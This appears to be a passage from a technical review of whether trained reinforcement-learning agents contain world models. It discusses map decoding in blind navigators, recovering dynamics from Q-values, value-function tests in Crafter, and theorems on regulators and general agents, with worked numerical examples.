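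Memory was essential to this performance. When Wijmans and colleagues limited an agent to its current observation, success fell to nearly zero. Success improved as they extended the memory, up to about 1,000 steps. Part of the loss may come from restricting an agent that had trained with unlimited memory. Agents trained with shorter memories did better, but even those with the longest limit tried, 256 steps, did not match the original agent.

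To look for a map, the researchers trained a decoding network to predict, from an agent's final memory, which places within 2.5 metres of its route were free to walk through. In new houses, the overlap between the predicted and true maps averaged 32.5 per cent of their combined area, compared with 12.5 per cent for the memory of an untrained network moved along the same routes. Both memories had received the same kind of information about the route, so the difference comes from training.

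The decoder is much more powerful than a linear probe, and its predictions draw partly on regularities it has learned. When an agent has walked along one wall, for example, the decoder often predicts a parallel wall to form a corridor. Wijmans and colleagues accept that the predictions depend on such regularities as well as on the agent's memory. On a simpler task, a linear classifier predicted with 98 per cent accuracy whether the last action had caused a collision.

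A second experiment tested whether an agent could use the stored information. The researchers copied the first agent's final memory into a second agent and trained it to make the same kind of trip from the original starting point. The second agent's path efficiency was 85.0 per cent. Second agents that started with an empty memory or the memory of an untrained network scored about 13 points lower, so the stored information accounts for roughly 13 of the 22 points gained over the first agent. The second agent took shortcuts through places the first had not visited, and the memory was equally useful for the return trip.

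Decoders that predicted the agent's earlier positions from its memory made larger errors for detours, which contribute little to finding the goal. This supports the task-relevant claim over the full-state claim, although detours may also be harder to decode for other reasons.

The same paper describes a weakly decodable agent, which navigates almost perfectly with a depth camera. The map overlap was 40.1 per cent for its trained memory and 42.9 per cent for an untrained one. On a measure that gives free and blocked space equal weight, the trained memory scored 61.8 per cent and the untrained one 53.1 per cent. Wijmans and colleagues call these results inconclusive. They suspect that agents build maps only when the task has no easier solution, and an agent that can see nearby walls has less need to remember them.

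### From reward estimates to dynamics

*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows et al., 2026) shows how to calculate an environment's dynamics, meaning the result of each action, from the values that some agents learn. These agents are *goal-conditioned*, meaning they take a goal g as part of their input. For each state s and action a, such an agent estimates Q(s, a, g), the total reward to expect after taking a and then following its policy for g. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ below 1.

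If these estimates are exact, they satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a, g) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [r(s′, g) + γV(s′, g)],

where the sum runs over possible next states s′, P is the chance of reaching each one, r is the reward on arrival, and V is the average Q-value of the actions that the policy takes from there. Q-learning uses experience of the environment to find Q. Letcher and colleagues start with a finished Q and solve for P.

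Anyone who has the agent's Q-values, its policy and the reward function can calculate the expression in square brackets. If M(s′, g) stands for this expression, then for a fixed state and action

Σ P(s′) · M(s′, g) = Q(g).

Each goal supplies one linear equation, and the unknowns are the probabilities of the next states.

Suppose an agent moves among three rooms. "Walk" always takes it from room 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, and from 3 to 1. "Jump" lands it in a random room. Arriving in the goal room earns 7 points, the discount factor γ is 0.5, and the policy is always to walk. Let M be the value of landing in the goal room. The agent earns 7 points and lands there again three steps later, so M = 7 + M/8, which gives M = 8. Landing one walk away from the goal room is worth half as much, and landing two walks away a quarter as much.

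| Goal | M, landing in room 1 | M, landing in room 2 | M, landing in room 3 | Q-value of jumping from room 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| room 1 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 3.8 |
| room 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 5.4 |

Let P₁, P₂ and P₃ be the chances that a jump from room 1 lands in each room. Then

8P₁ + 2P₂ + 4P₃ = 3.8,
4P₁ + 8P₂ + 2P₃ = 5.4,
P₁ + P₂ + P₃ = 1.

Replacing P₃ with 1 − P₁ − P₂ gives 4P₁ − 2P₂ = −0.2 and 2P₁ + 6P₂ = 3.4. The solution is P₁ = 0.2, P₂ = 0.5 and P₃ = 0.3, although the policy never jumps.

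One goal would not have been enough to determine where the jump leads. If the jump's value for reaching room 1 were 4, it might always land in room 3, or it might land in room 1 a third of the time and in room 2 otherwise. Its value for reaching room 2 would distinguish these cases, because it would be 2 in the first and 6.67 in the second. If the researcher knows that jumps are not random, one goal is enough, because only room 3 has a value of 4 for reaching room 1.

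Letcher and colleagues prove conditions that follow the same pattern. The results in the table assume exact Q-values, and those for finite environments hold for almost all reward functions.

| Environment | Goals that suffice |
|---|---|
| finite, not random | 1 |
| finite, at most N known next states per action | N − 1 |
| finite, at most N next states, but not known which | 2N − 1 |
| finite, any next state possible | as many as there are states |
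| continuous, not random, reward for coming close to the goal | goals covering the whole state space and a margin around it |

In some random environments with four or more states, no single reward function suffices, even with exact values for every policy and discount factor.

Small errors in the values can also have a large effect. If γ in the three-room example were 0.99 instead of 0.5, the three values of M for a goal would be about 236, 233 and 231. A 1 per cent error in the agent's estimate would then be about as large as the difference between the values for landing in neighbouring rooms.

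### Extracting a model from trained agents

For larger problems, Letcher and colleagues train a second network to predict next states that make the Bellman equation hold as closely as possible. This method, *P-learning*, uses the agent's values, policy and rewards but no new experience of the environment.

One test of P-learning used Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. The agent trained on only four goals, each a target position for the fingertip, far fewer than the theorem for continuous environments requires. Its Q-values were poor, with a normalized mean squared error of 0.57, but the extracted model's error was only 0.00012. This may be because P-learning depends on how values at neighbouring states relate to each other, which may be right even when the values are wrong.

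The researchers then trained new policies entirely inside the extracted model. These policies were nearly optimal on the real task for three unfamiliar goals, including one that required a particular joint velocity, although the original agent had trained only on positions. Across networks of different sizes, agents that earned more reward gave more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between reward and model error. The accuracy of the extracted dynamics therefore probably depends on the values the extraction network receives.

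In MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to climb a hill, models extracted from agents trained on position goals and agents trained on velocity goals were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. Letcher and colleagues take this as a sign that agents with different objectives can encode similar models. But the shared errors could also come from the extraction method, which was the same for both.

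P-learning recovers information that the values, policy and rewards contain together. It does not show that the agent's network calculates next states or uses such predictions to choose actions. A plain table of exact Q-values for enough goals would give the same result, much like the tic-tac-toe lookup table that Li and colleagues decline to call a model. The method also does not cover partially observed tasks or agents that do not learn Q-values, which excludes ordinary PPO agents. (Richens and colleagues recover dynamics from a policy's choices instead.)

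### Changing one thing at a time in Crafter

A PPO agent estimates the value of each state, and researchers can test how that estimate responds to changes in the state. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) does this in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent earns one point the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, such as making a pickaxe or collecting a diamond, and gains or loses a tenth of a point when its health rises or falls. It has no memory and receives a symbolic description of its surroundings instead of an image.

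Only an agent with an iron pickaxe can collect a diamond. Naderi and colleagues took 3,483 states from just before a successful collection and made four versions of each, covering every combination of diamond present or absent and pickaxe present or absent. The value estimate was highest for the version with both in 95.61 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance.

| Change | Expected result | Cases that passed |
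|---|---|---|
| iron ore and stone pickaxe, each present or absent | highest value with both | 87.67% |
| ripe plant replaced by an unripe one | lower value | 99.31% |
| visible water added, at different levels of health and thirst | largest gain when health is low and thirst is high | 82.25% |
| visible cow added, at different levels of health and hunger | largest gain when health is low and hunger is high | 83.24% |
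| early and late inventories swapped | lower value with the late inventory in both scenes | 89.1% |

The diamond test cannot distinguish a value function that relates the diamond to the pickaxe from one that scores each item separately. A function that always adds 0.6 for a diamond and 0.1 for a pickaxe would still rank the version with both highest, at 0.7. A better test would measure whether the pickaxe adds more value when a diamond is present. The inventory result makes separate scoring less likely, because carrying more items usually lowered the estimate, but that test changed the whole inventory at once. The water test does check for an interaction. In 98.47 per cent of cases with low health, visible water added more value when the agent was thirsty than when it was not.

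The test also failed for stone. A state with stone and a wooden pickaxe typically had a lower value than the same state without the pickaxe, even though the agent needs the pickaxe to collect stone. The lower value could be correct, because an agent without a pickaxe may still earn the reward for making one, so the result does not prove that the value function lacks the rule.

Naderi and colleagues conclude that the value function contains a "world model", which they describe as a means of predicting the future that requires internalizing the environment's dynamics. Their results support a narrower conclusion, that the value function responds to many of the conditions on which reward depends. The diamond states came from one step before the reward, so a network could pass the test by associating that combination of conditions with an imminent reward, without predicting that the diamond disappears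 from the map and enters the inventory. The three-room example also shows that different dynamics can produce the same value when there is only one goal.

The results also do not meet Li and colleagues' definition, because the diamond and pickaxe are explicit in the input and the tests examine an output, not internal activations. PPO uses the value estimate during training, but the trained policy does not use it to choose actions. All these tests used a single trained agent, which collected a diamond in only 35 per cent of episodes.

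### Which differences matter

The agents differ from the Atari agents in several ways at once.

| Agents | What good performance requires | Goals | What researchers examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari agents trained with PPO | enough of the game to score | one per game | encoder features |
| Sliding-puzzle agents | the arrangement of all tiles | one | encoder features |
| Blind navigation agents | information from earlier steps | a new destination each episode | memory |
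| Reacher and MountainCar agents | good actions for each goal | four | Q-values |
| Crafter agent | progress through 22 achievements | one reward function | value estimates |

The number of goals cannot explain all the differences in decodability, because the sliding-puzzle agents have a single goal and the arrangement can still be decoded from their features. For dynamics, however, the proofs of Letcher and colleagues isolate the effect of adding goals. In the three-room example, adding a second goal removes the ambiguity about the dynamics, while the environment and policy stay the same.

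Variety in the environment may matter too. When Wijmans and colleagues trained a blind agent in one house with fixed coordinates, it learned nearly perfect routes there, stopped following walls, and failed completely elsewhere. This comparison shows an effect on behaviour, but not whether the agent's memory held less of a map.

The most plausible explanation for the contrast with Pong is that the tasks demand different things, but this is a conjecture. The comparison of blind and sighted navigators nearly tests it, but the two also had different networks and were trained in different houses. The sliding-puzzle agents differ from the 2019 Atari agents in design as well as task. They have several layers between the encoder and the action, while the Atari agents had only one, so the puzzle agents' encoders may have had less need to reduce the image to a move.

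The type of test also affects what researchers can find. None of these studies both probed an agent's features and measured how its value estimate responded to changed inputs, so they do not show how often the two methods would disagree.

The sliding puzzle would allow a cleaner test of task demands. Researchers could train two agents with the same network and photographs, rewarding one for placing every tile and the other for placing a single tile, and then probe both encoders and an untrained one on the same images. If the other seven tiles were much harder to decode from the second agent, the difference in reward would probably be the cause.

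## How the cases measure up against the theorems

Conant and Ashby's proof requires so little of a regulator that a constant action can count as a model. Later theorems either assume much more about what the agent can do or redefine "model". Their assumptions exclude most of the agents in the earlier sections, so those agents' competence and weakly decodable environment state don't contradict any of these theorems.

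### Cancelling a steady disturbance

The internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in 1976, concerns controllers that have to cancel an outside disturbance or follow an outside signal. As Ruffini summarises it, the classical result covers linear systems whose laws stay the same over time. To bring its error to zero even if the system differs slightly from the designer's description, a controller must contain a copy of the rule that generates the disturbance.

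A heated room with a steady draught is a simple example. Let e be how far the room is below its target temperature, u the heating, and d the cooling from the draught, whose strength the controller does not know:

eₜ₊₁ = 0.5eₜ + d − uₜ.

If d is 3 and the heater responds only to the current error, with u = 0.5e, the error settles at 3. A stronger response makes the error smaller but cannot remove it, because zero error would mean zero heating.

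A controller with memory could use u = 0.5e + 0.25m, where m adds up past errors, so that mₜ₊₁ = mₜ + eₜ. The memory stops changing only when the error is zero, and 0.25m must then offset the draught, so m is 12. With no error left, the memory's update rule becomes mₜ₊₁ = mₜ, which is also the rule for a constant draught. To cancel a sine-wave disturbance, the controller would need an oscillator of the same frequency.

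A linear probe could read the strength of the draught, d, exactly from m. But m settles at four times d whatever the room's own constant is, so it carries no information about that constant, which is 0.5 in the equation. The principle requires a model of the disturbance, which may be a small part of the environment.

For nonlinear systems, Ruffini lists several further conditions under which engineers can build such a controller, and notes that without them no complete counterpart of the principle is generally available. Atari games are far from linear, and their agents don't have to hold an error at exactly zero. The walking oscillators are no counterexample either, because the random pushes in Raffin and colleagues' tests follow no rule that a controller could copy, and the oscillators do not cancel them. Even the PD controllers at the joints only partly correct for a constant load, since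 their torque grows only with the joint's error.

### A regulator with a single belief

Virgo and colleagues define "model" differently. For each internal state x of an agent, an observer chooses a set ψ(x) of environment states that the agent supposedly considers possible. For these beliefs to be consistent, the set for the agent's next internal state must include every environment state that the agent's action could produce from a state in ψ(x) and that fits the new sensor reading. It may also include others, which amounts to forgetting.

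To prove this, let R be a set of acceptable pairs of agent state and environment state that the system never leaves once inside. Let the belief ψ(x) be the set of all environment states that R pairs with agent state x. If y is in ψ(x), then (x, y) is in R, so the next pair is also in R. The next environment state is therefore in the belief for the agent's next state, as the consistency condition requires. Because every pair in R is acceptable, the observer can also say that the agent always believes its goal is satisfied.

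Koul and colleagues' Freeway agent, which has one internal state and always presses Up, shows how little this can amount to. A simplified environment could have five situations. As the agent presses Up, situation 1 leads to 2, 2 leads to 3, and 3 leads back to 1. Situation 4 is acceptable but leads to 5, a permanent failure.

The system never leaves the set {1, 2, 3}, so the observer credits the agent with the belief "the situation is 1, 2 or 3", which is always true. After one step, 1, 2 and 3 become 2, 3 and 1, so the belief stays the same. If a sensor then reveals that the situation is 2, a careful reasoner would rule out 1 and 3. The agent has only one internal state, so its belief remains {1, 2, 3}, which the definition permits as forgetting. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which also has a model by this standard.

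In Singh and colleagues' task with two identical-looking states, an agent with two internal states can alternate between actions A and B. An observer can interpret this agent as being completely certain of the hidden state from the second step onwards and correctly changing its belief at every step. If someone switched the hidden state, the belief would be wrong for one step.

An agent cannot have more distinct beliefs than internal states, because its belief depends only on its internal state. Koul and colleagues' smallest Pong machine has three states, so an observer can attribute at most three distinct beliefs to it, too few to describe where the ball is.

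The proof covers deterministic systems in discrete time, and Virgo and colleagues say it is not obvious how to extend it to random ones. It therefore doesn't cover games with sticky actions or agents that choose actions randomly. Virgo and colleagues contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue, and suggest that what matters is how closely an agent's internal state is intertwined with its environment. They don't yet have a measure of this.

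Ruffini's own theorem treats the amount of model as a matter of degree. It compares the shortest description of the world's output with the regulator switched on and with it switched off. Suppose the regulator shortens that description by Δ bits, and assume that shorter programs are more probable in advance. Any particular pairing of a world and a regulator that share M bits of information then has a probability of at most C · 2^(M−Δ), where C is an unspecified constant. For the same Δ, sharing ten fewer bits makes the bound 1,024 times lower. The theorem also applies to open-loop regulators. However, the bound can't be calculated for an actual Pong agent, because no algorithm can compute shortest descriptions in general.

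### Reading probabilities from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues return to the ordinary sense of a model, which is something that predicts what an action will do. They assume the environment has finitely many states, every state is reachable from every other, and the transition probabilities never change. They also assume the agent sees the full state, has at least two actions and chooses without randomness.

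The agent's goals can consist of several steps in order and can include alternatives joined by "or". Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that has to repair a machine or find an engineer. The *depth* n of a goal is the number of steps in its longest alternative. The agent meets the regret bound if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

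If the robot meets such a bound, its choice between repairing and fetching help reveals something about which is more likely to work. Richens and colleagues build goals that exploit this. Let p be the unknown probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The agent can satisfy the goal in two ways:

- start with action a, then try a in state s a total of N times and land in s′ at most k times
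- start with action b, then make the same N tries and land in s′ more than k times.

After its first action, the agent cannot improve its odds, because it can always return to s and each try succeeds with the same probability p. The number of landings therefore follows a binomial distribution. A researcher gives the agent this goal for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and records only its first action each time.

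The table shows what happens when p is 0.3 and N is 10.

| k | Chance of at most k | Chance of more than k | Choice of an optimal agent | Choice of an agent with δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | more than k | more than k |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | more than k | more than k |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | more than k | either |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | at most k | either |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | at most k | at most k |

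The optimal agent switches at k = 3, which gives an estimate of 0.3. The less reliable agent may choose the weaker alternative whenever it is at least half as likely to succeed as the stronger one. It can therefore switch at k = 2, 3 or 4, which gives an estimate between 0.2 and 0.4.

In general, the switch has to occur fairly close to the average number of landings, Np, because a binomial count rarely strays far from its average. This leads to the error bound

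|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ),

where p̂ is the estimate. Making N tries requires a goal of depth 2N + 1, so the ten tries above have depth 21, and the bound for δ = 0.5 is about 0.2.

The error bound shrinks towards zero as the depth grows, even for an agent that often fails, but the required depth can be very large. To guarantee an error of at most 0.01 when p is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the agent has to meet its regret bound for goals with more than 5,500 steps. For rare events, the error bound can be larger than p itself. With a depth of 101 and p = 0.001, even a perfect agent is only guaranteed to reveal p to within 0.0045, which is more than four times p. If p is exactly 0 or 1, the error bound is zero and the procedure recovers p exactly.

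The proof uses only a small family of the goals up to depth n, of the kind in the table. Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the procedure on agents that broke the regret bound, in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about the procedure's accuracy. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents mastered deeper goals.

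A second theorem covers agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, meaning goals they must achieve with their next step. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind reveals no useful limits on the transition probabilities. Such an agent only has to pick the action most likely to work, which doesn't require estimating how likely that is. If action a reaches the goal with probability 0.9 and action b with 0.8, the best choice is a, just as it would be if the probabilities were 0.2 and 0.1.

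Richens and colleagues point out that their main theorem shows only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it. They also infer that the model must be in the network's activations, since the activations determine the policy. However, the activations at any one moment need to support only one choice for one goal. The model's probabilities come from comparing choices across many goals, so a probe of the features for a single goal could find very little, even in an agent that meets all the theorem's assumptions.

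### Random choices and hidden states

The assumption that the agent is deterministic excludes PPO agents, which sample their actions from a probability distribution. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, February 2026) removed this assumption. The researcher now has to estimate how often the agent starts with a and how often with b, and look for the value of k at which the more frequent choice switches.

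The extension requires δ to be below ½ because an agent with no information about p can always achieve at least half the best possible chance of success. On every goal, it can toss a fair coin to choose its first action and then pursue the alternative it picked. One alternative has chance F and the other 1 − F, so the agent's overall chance is ½F + ½(1 − F) = ½, and the best possible chance is never above 1.

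Randomness also loosens the error bound somewhat. With 1,000 tries, p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.022, compared with 0.017 for a deterministic agent.

Cifuentes then shows that the same bound holds when the agent cannot see the full state. This seems to imply that even an agent whose observations are all identical must encode how its world works. The bound still holds because the goals refer to the hidden states and have no time limit. The agent only has to compare two probabilities at the start. After its first action it can move at random, because it will eventually make all N tries whether or not it detects them. Cifuentes acknowledges that an agent could achieve such a goal without detecting that it had, that the result does not extend to goals about observations, and that it might not hold if the agent were penalised for taking time.

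The coin-tossing agent in the corridor with the reversed square also shows how much the time limit matters. If the goal is only to reach the end eventually, this slow agent is optimal and has zero regret.

Cifuentes also found that much simpler goals are enough. Each goal offers a choice between landing in s′ on all r tries, which has probability pʳ, and missing it on all q tries, which has probability (1 − p)^q. If p is 0.3, one landing is less likely than three misses in a row (0.343) but more likely than four (0.240). An optimal agent's choices in these two cases show that p is between 0.276 and 0.318, even though the deeper goal has only nine steps.

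### When an agent has to remember

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, March 2026) replaces the guarantee for every goal with a limit on average regret. Nayebi calls the results *selection theorems* because they can be used to infer what is inside an agent from how well it performs. For fully observed environments, Nayebi proves a version of the result of Richens and colleagues that also allows random choices. Under the weaker assumption about regret, the bound on the average error never falls below the average regret, however deep the goals are, because an agent can have low average regret and still fail completely on some transitions.

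The results on memory concern partially observed tasks and use bets. A *test* is a fixed sequence of actions and an event that may follow, such as "go right twice and reach the goal". The agent bets on whether the event will happen, given what it has observed so far.

Suppose that two histories end in the same observation. After one of them the event has a probability of at least ½ + γ, and after the other at most ½ − γ. If the agent's memory is in the same state after both, it has to bet the same way, and it bets "yes" with some probability x. It is then wrong with probability 1 − x after the first history and x after the second, and these add up to 1. A wrong bet costs at least 4γ/(1 + 2γ) of the best possible success rate. Averaged over the two histories, the regret is therefore at least 2γ/(1 + 2γ). If the evaluation produces such pairs, with a test that separates them, in a fraction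 Q of cases, the average regret is at least

Q · 2γ / (1 + 2γ).

An agent with lower regret than this must keep some of those histories apart in its memory.

The icy corridor shows how this depends on the tests. An agent stands in the second of three squares, with the goal just beyond the third. If its only step so far succeeded, the probability of ice is 1/3, and the next two steps right will both succeed with probability 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/4 = 0.75. If it has slipped once, the floor must be icy, and the probability that both steps succeed is 0.25. An agent that forgets the slip has an average regret of at least 1/3 on bets about reaching the goal in two steps. But it doesn't need to remember the slip to reach the goal, because going right is best in either case.

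For the same reason, the theorem cannot rule out an agent that ignores distinctions that rarely matter. Nayebi also has to exclude evaluations in which one answer is almost always right, since an agent that always gave that answer would do well without any memory.

Bets of this kind do not reveal the agent's full predictions, because an agent that bets "yes" might put the event's probability at 0.6 or 0.9. Nayebi therefore adds a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. Varying that chance shows when the agent switches from one to the other, much as varying k does in the procedure of Richens and colleagues.

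### The cases side by side

The table lists the main cases with the variable or relation that researchers looked for in each.

| Agent | Competent? | Goals | Does the task require the variable? | What researchers tested | Claim affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari agents trained with PPO in 2019 | yes in Pong, Boxing and Breakout | one per game | ball in Pong: probably; game score: no | linear probe on features | evidence against full-state; task-relevant undecided |
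| Bowling agent | fairly, with 60 points | one | pins: no, because the game always unfolds the same way | same code in place of every frame | evidence against full-state |
| Walking oscillators | best in Swimmer, moderate elsewhere | one per robot | posture: no on flat ground, yes with pushes | control without observing the robot's posture | evidence against full-state |
| Coin-tossing corridor agent | arrives, but slowly | one | position: only if time is short | exact calculation | counterexample to full-state if slow arrival counts |
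| Memoryless agent in POPGym's easy maze | yes, 0.961 out of 1 | one | route so far: hardly at all | network without memory | refutes only the prediction that the maze requires a record |
| Pong agents that follow the opponent | yes, until the opponent changes | one | ball: yes, but the opponent's paddle normally reveals it | hidden or frozen opponent | evidence against the version that names the ball; task-relevant intact |
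| CoinRun agents | yes at reaching the end of a level | one | coin: no, while it stays at the end | moved coin | task-relevant intact |
| Sliding-puzzle agents | yes, on familiar photographs | one | every tile: yes | linear probe on features | fits full-state and task-relevant |
| Blind navigators | yes, 95.1% of trips | many destinations, one at a time | information from earlier steps: yes | map decoder and transplanted memory | supports task-relevant |
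| Reacher agent | unclear, as its value estimates were poor | four | dynamics: yes | model extracted from values | fits many-goals without meeting its assumptions |
| Crafter agent | partly, with a diamond in 35% of episodes | one reward function | links between items: yes | changed items in the input | weak support for task-relevant |

The weakly decodable agents weaken the full-state claim most, but none of the theorems implies that claim. The internal model principle requires only a copy of the disturbance. Richens and colleagues recover dynamics from an agent that already sees the state, and Nayebi's results concern the distinctions that the evaluation tests. The parity regulator, which controls perfectly while ignoring half the state, is compatible with all these theorems.

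The Pong agents violate several assumptions made by Richens and colleagues. A single frame does not show which way the ball is moving. The score never goes down during a game, so most states are unreachable from later ones unless a new game counts as a continuation. Most importantly, an ordinary Pong agent takes no goal as input. A researcher cannot ask it to let the ball past at most three times in ten, so there are no choices to compare.

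The Bowling and Freeway machines fit the definitions of Virgo and colleagues exactly, because both are finite machines in deterministic games. The Freeway agent has a single belief, while the Bowling agent's beliefs can change as its counter advances. The oscillators are similar if one treats time as a series of small steps. However, a push may take the robot out of the set R, in which case the theorem guarantees nothing.

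Nayebi's memory theorem applies most directly to the memoryless agents. In the T-shaped maze, an agent that forgets the sign guesses the reward's location wrong half the time. In POPGym's easy escape maze, remembering the route could add so little to the score that forgetting it causes almost no regret, so the theorem implies little about memory there.

The same arithmetic helps explain how the Pong shortcut survives training, because it applies whether an agent forgot a distinction or its encoder discarded it. Suppose the ball and the opponent's paddle call for different bets in 1 per cent of cases, with γ = ¼. An agent that ignores the ball then need incur an average regret of only about 0.3 per cent. Freezing the opponent makes such cases common.

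Freezing the opponent or moving the coin also changes the environment rather than the goal. In 2024 Richens and Everitt proved a separate theorem, that agents able to adapt to many such changes must have learned which variables influence which. Richens and colleagues note that adapting to such changes takes more knowledge than pursuing many goals in a fixed environment. Most of the Pong agents do not adapt, so the 2024 theorem does not apply to them either.

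The agents with readable internals don't meet the premises either. The blind navigators come close because they take a destination as input. But each destination is a goal of depth 1, and the bound of Richens and colleagues guarantees nothing at that depth. The navigators also cannot see the walls. The Reacher agent worked with continuous positions and had only four goals. Researchers still recovered a rough map from the navigators and accurate dynamics from the Reacher agent's values. Meeting the theorems' conditions therefore guarantees that an agent has a model, but agents can also acquire one without meeting them.

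### How much this means for ordinary controllers

Thobani's worry about triviality applies with some force to Virgo and colleagues' theorem, under which a doorstop has a model, and they largely accept this. Conant and Ashby concluded that engineers should design every regulator by first building a model, but Virgo and colleagues explicitly decline to draw that lesson from their own theorem.

The results for general agents are not trivial, but a critic can object that the goals are close to direct tests of the information the agent is shown to have. An agent that correctly chooses between "at most three times in ten" and "more than three times in ten" is in effect answering a question about a probability. Nayebi's bets are explicitly questions of this kind. It is not surprising that an agent that answers enough of them correctly carries the information in the answers.

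This objection is fair for the particular goals in the proofs, but less so for the general idea. The maintenance robot has an ordinary reason to compare its chances of repairing the machine with its chances of finding an engineer, and an agent that faces many such choices cannot do consistently well if it ignores the probabilities. Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents, which is reasonable if "model" means information that someone could extract from the policy. This does not imply that engineers have to build a separate component that predicts the next state, or that training will produce one.

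The theorems establish much less about a controller with one goal. The result on immediate outcomes shows that even perfect choices may not constrain the transition probabilities at all, and the three-room example showed that the values for a single goal can fit several different dynamics. Nayebi's memory theorem applies to narrow tasks, but only once someone has identified two histories that require different responses, and identifying them already largely shows that the agent needs to distinguish them.
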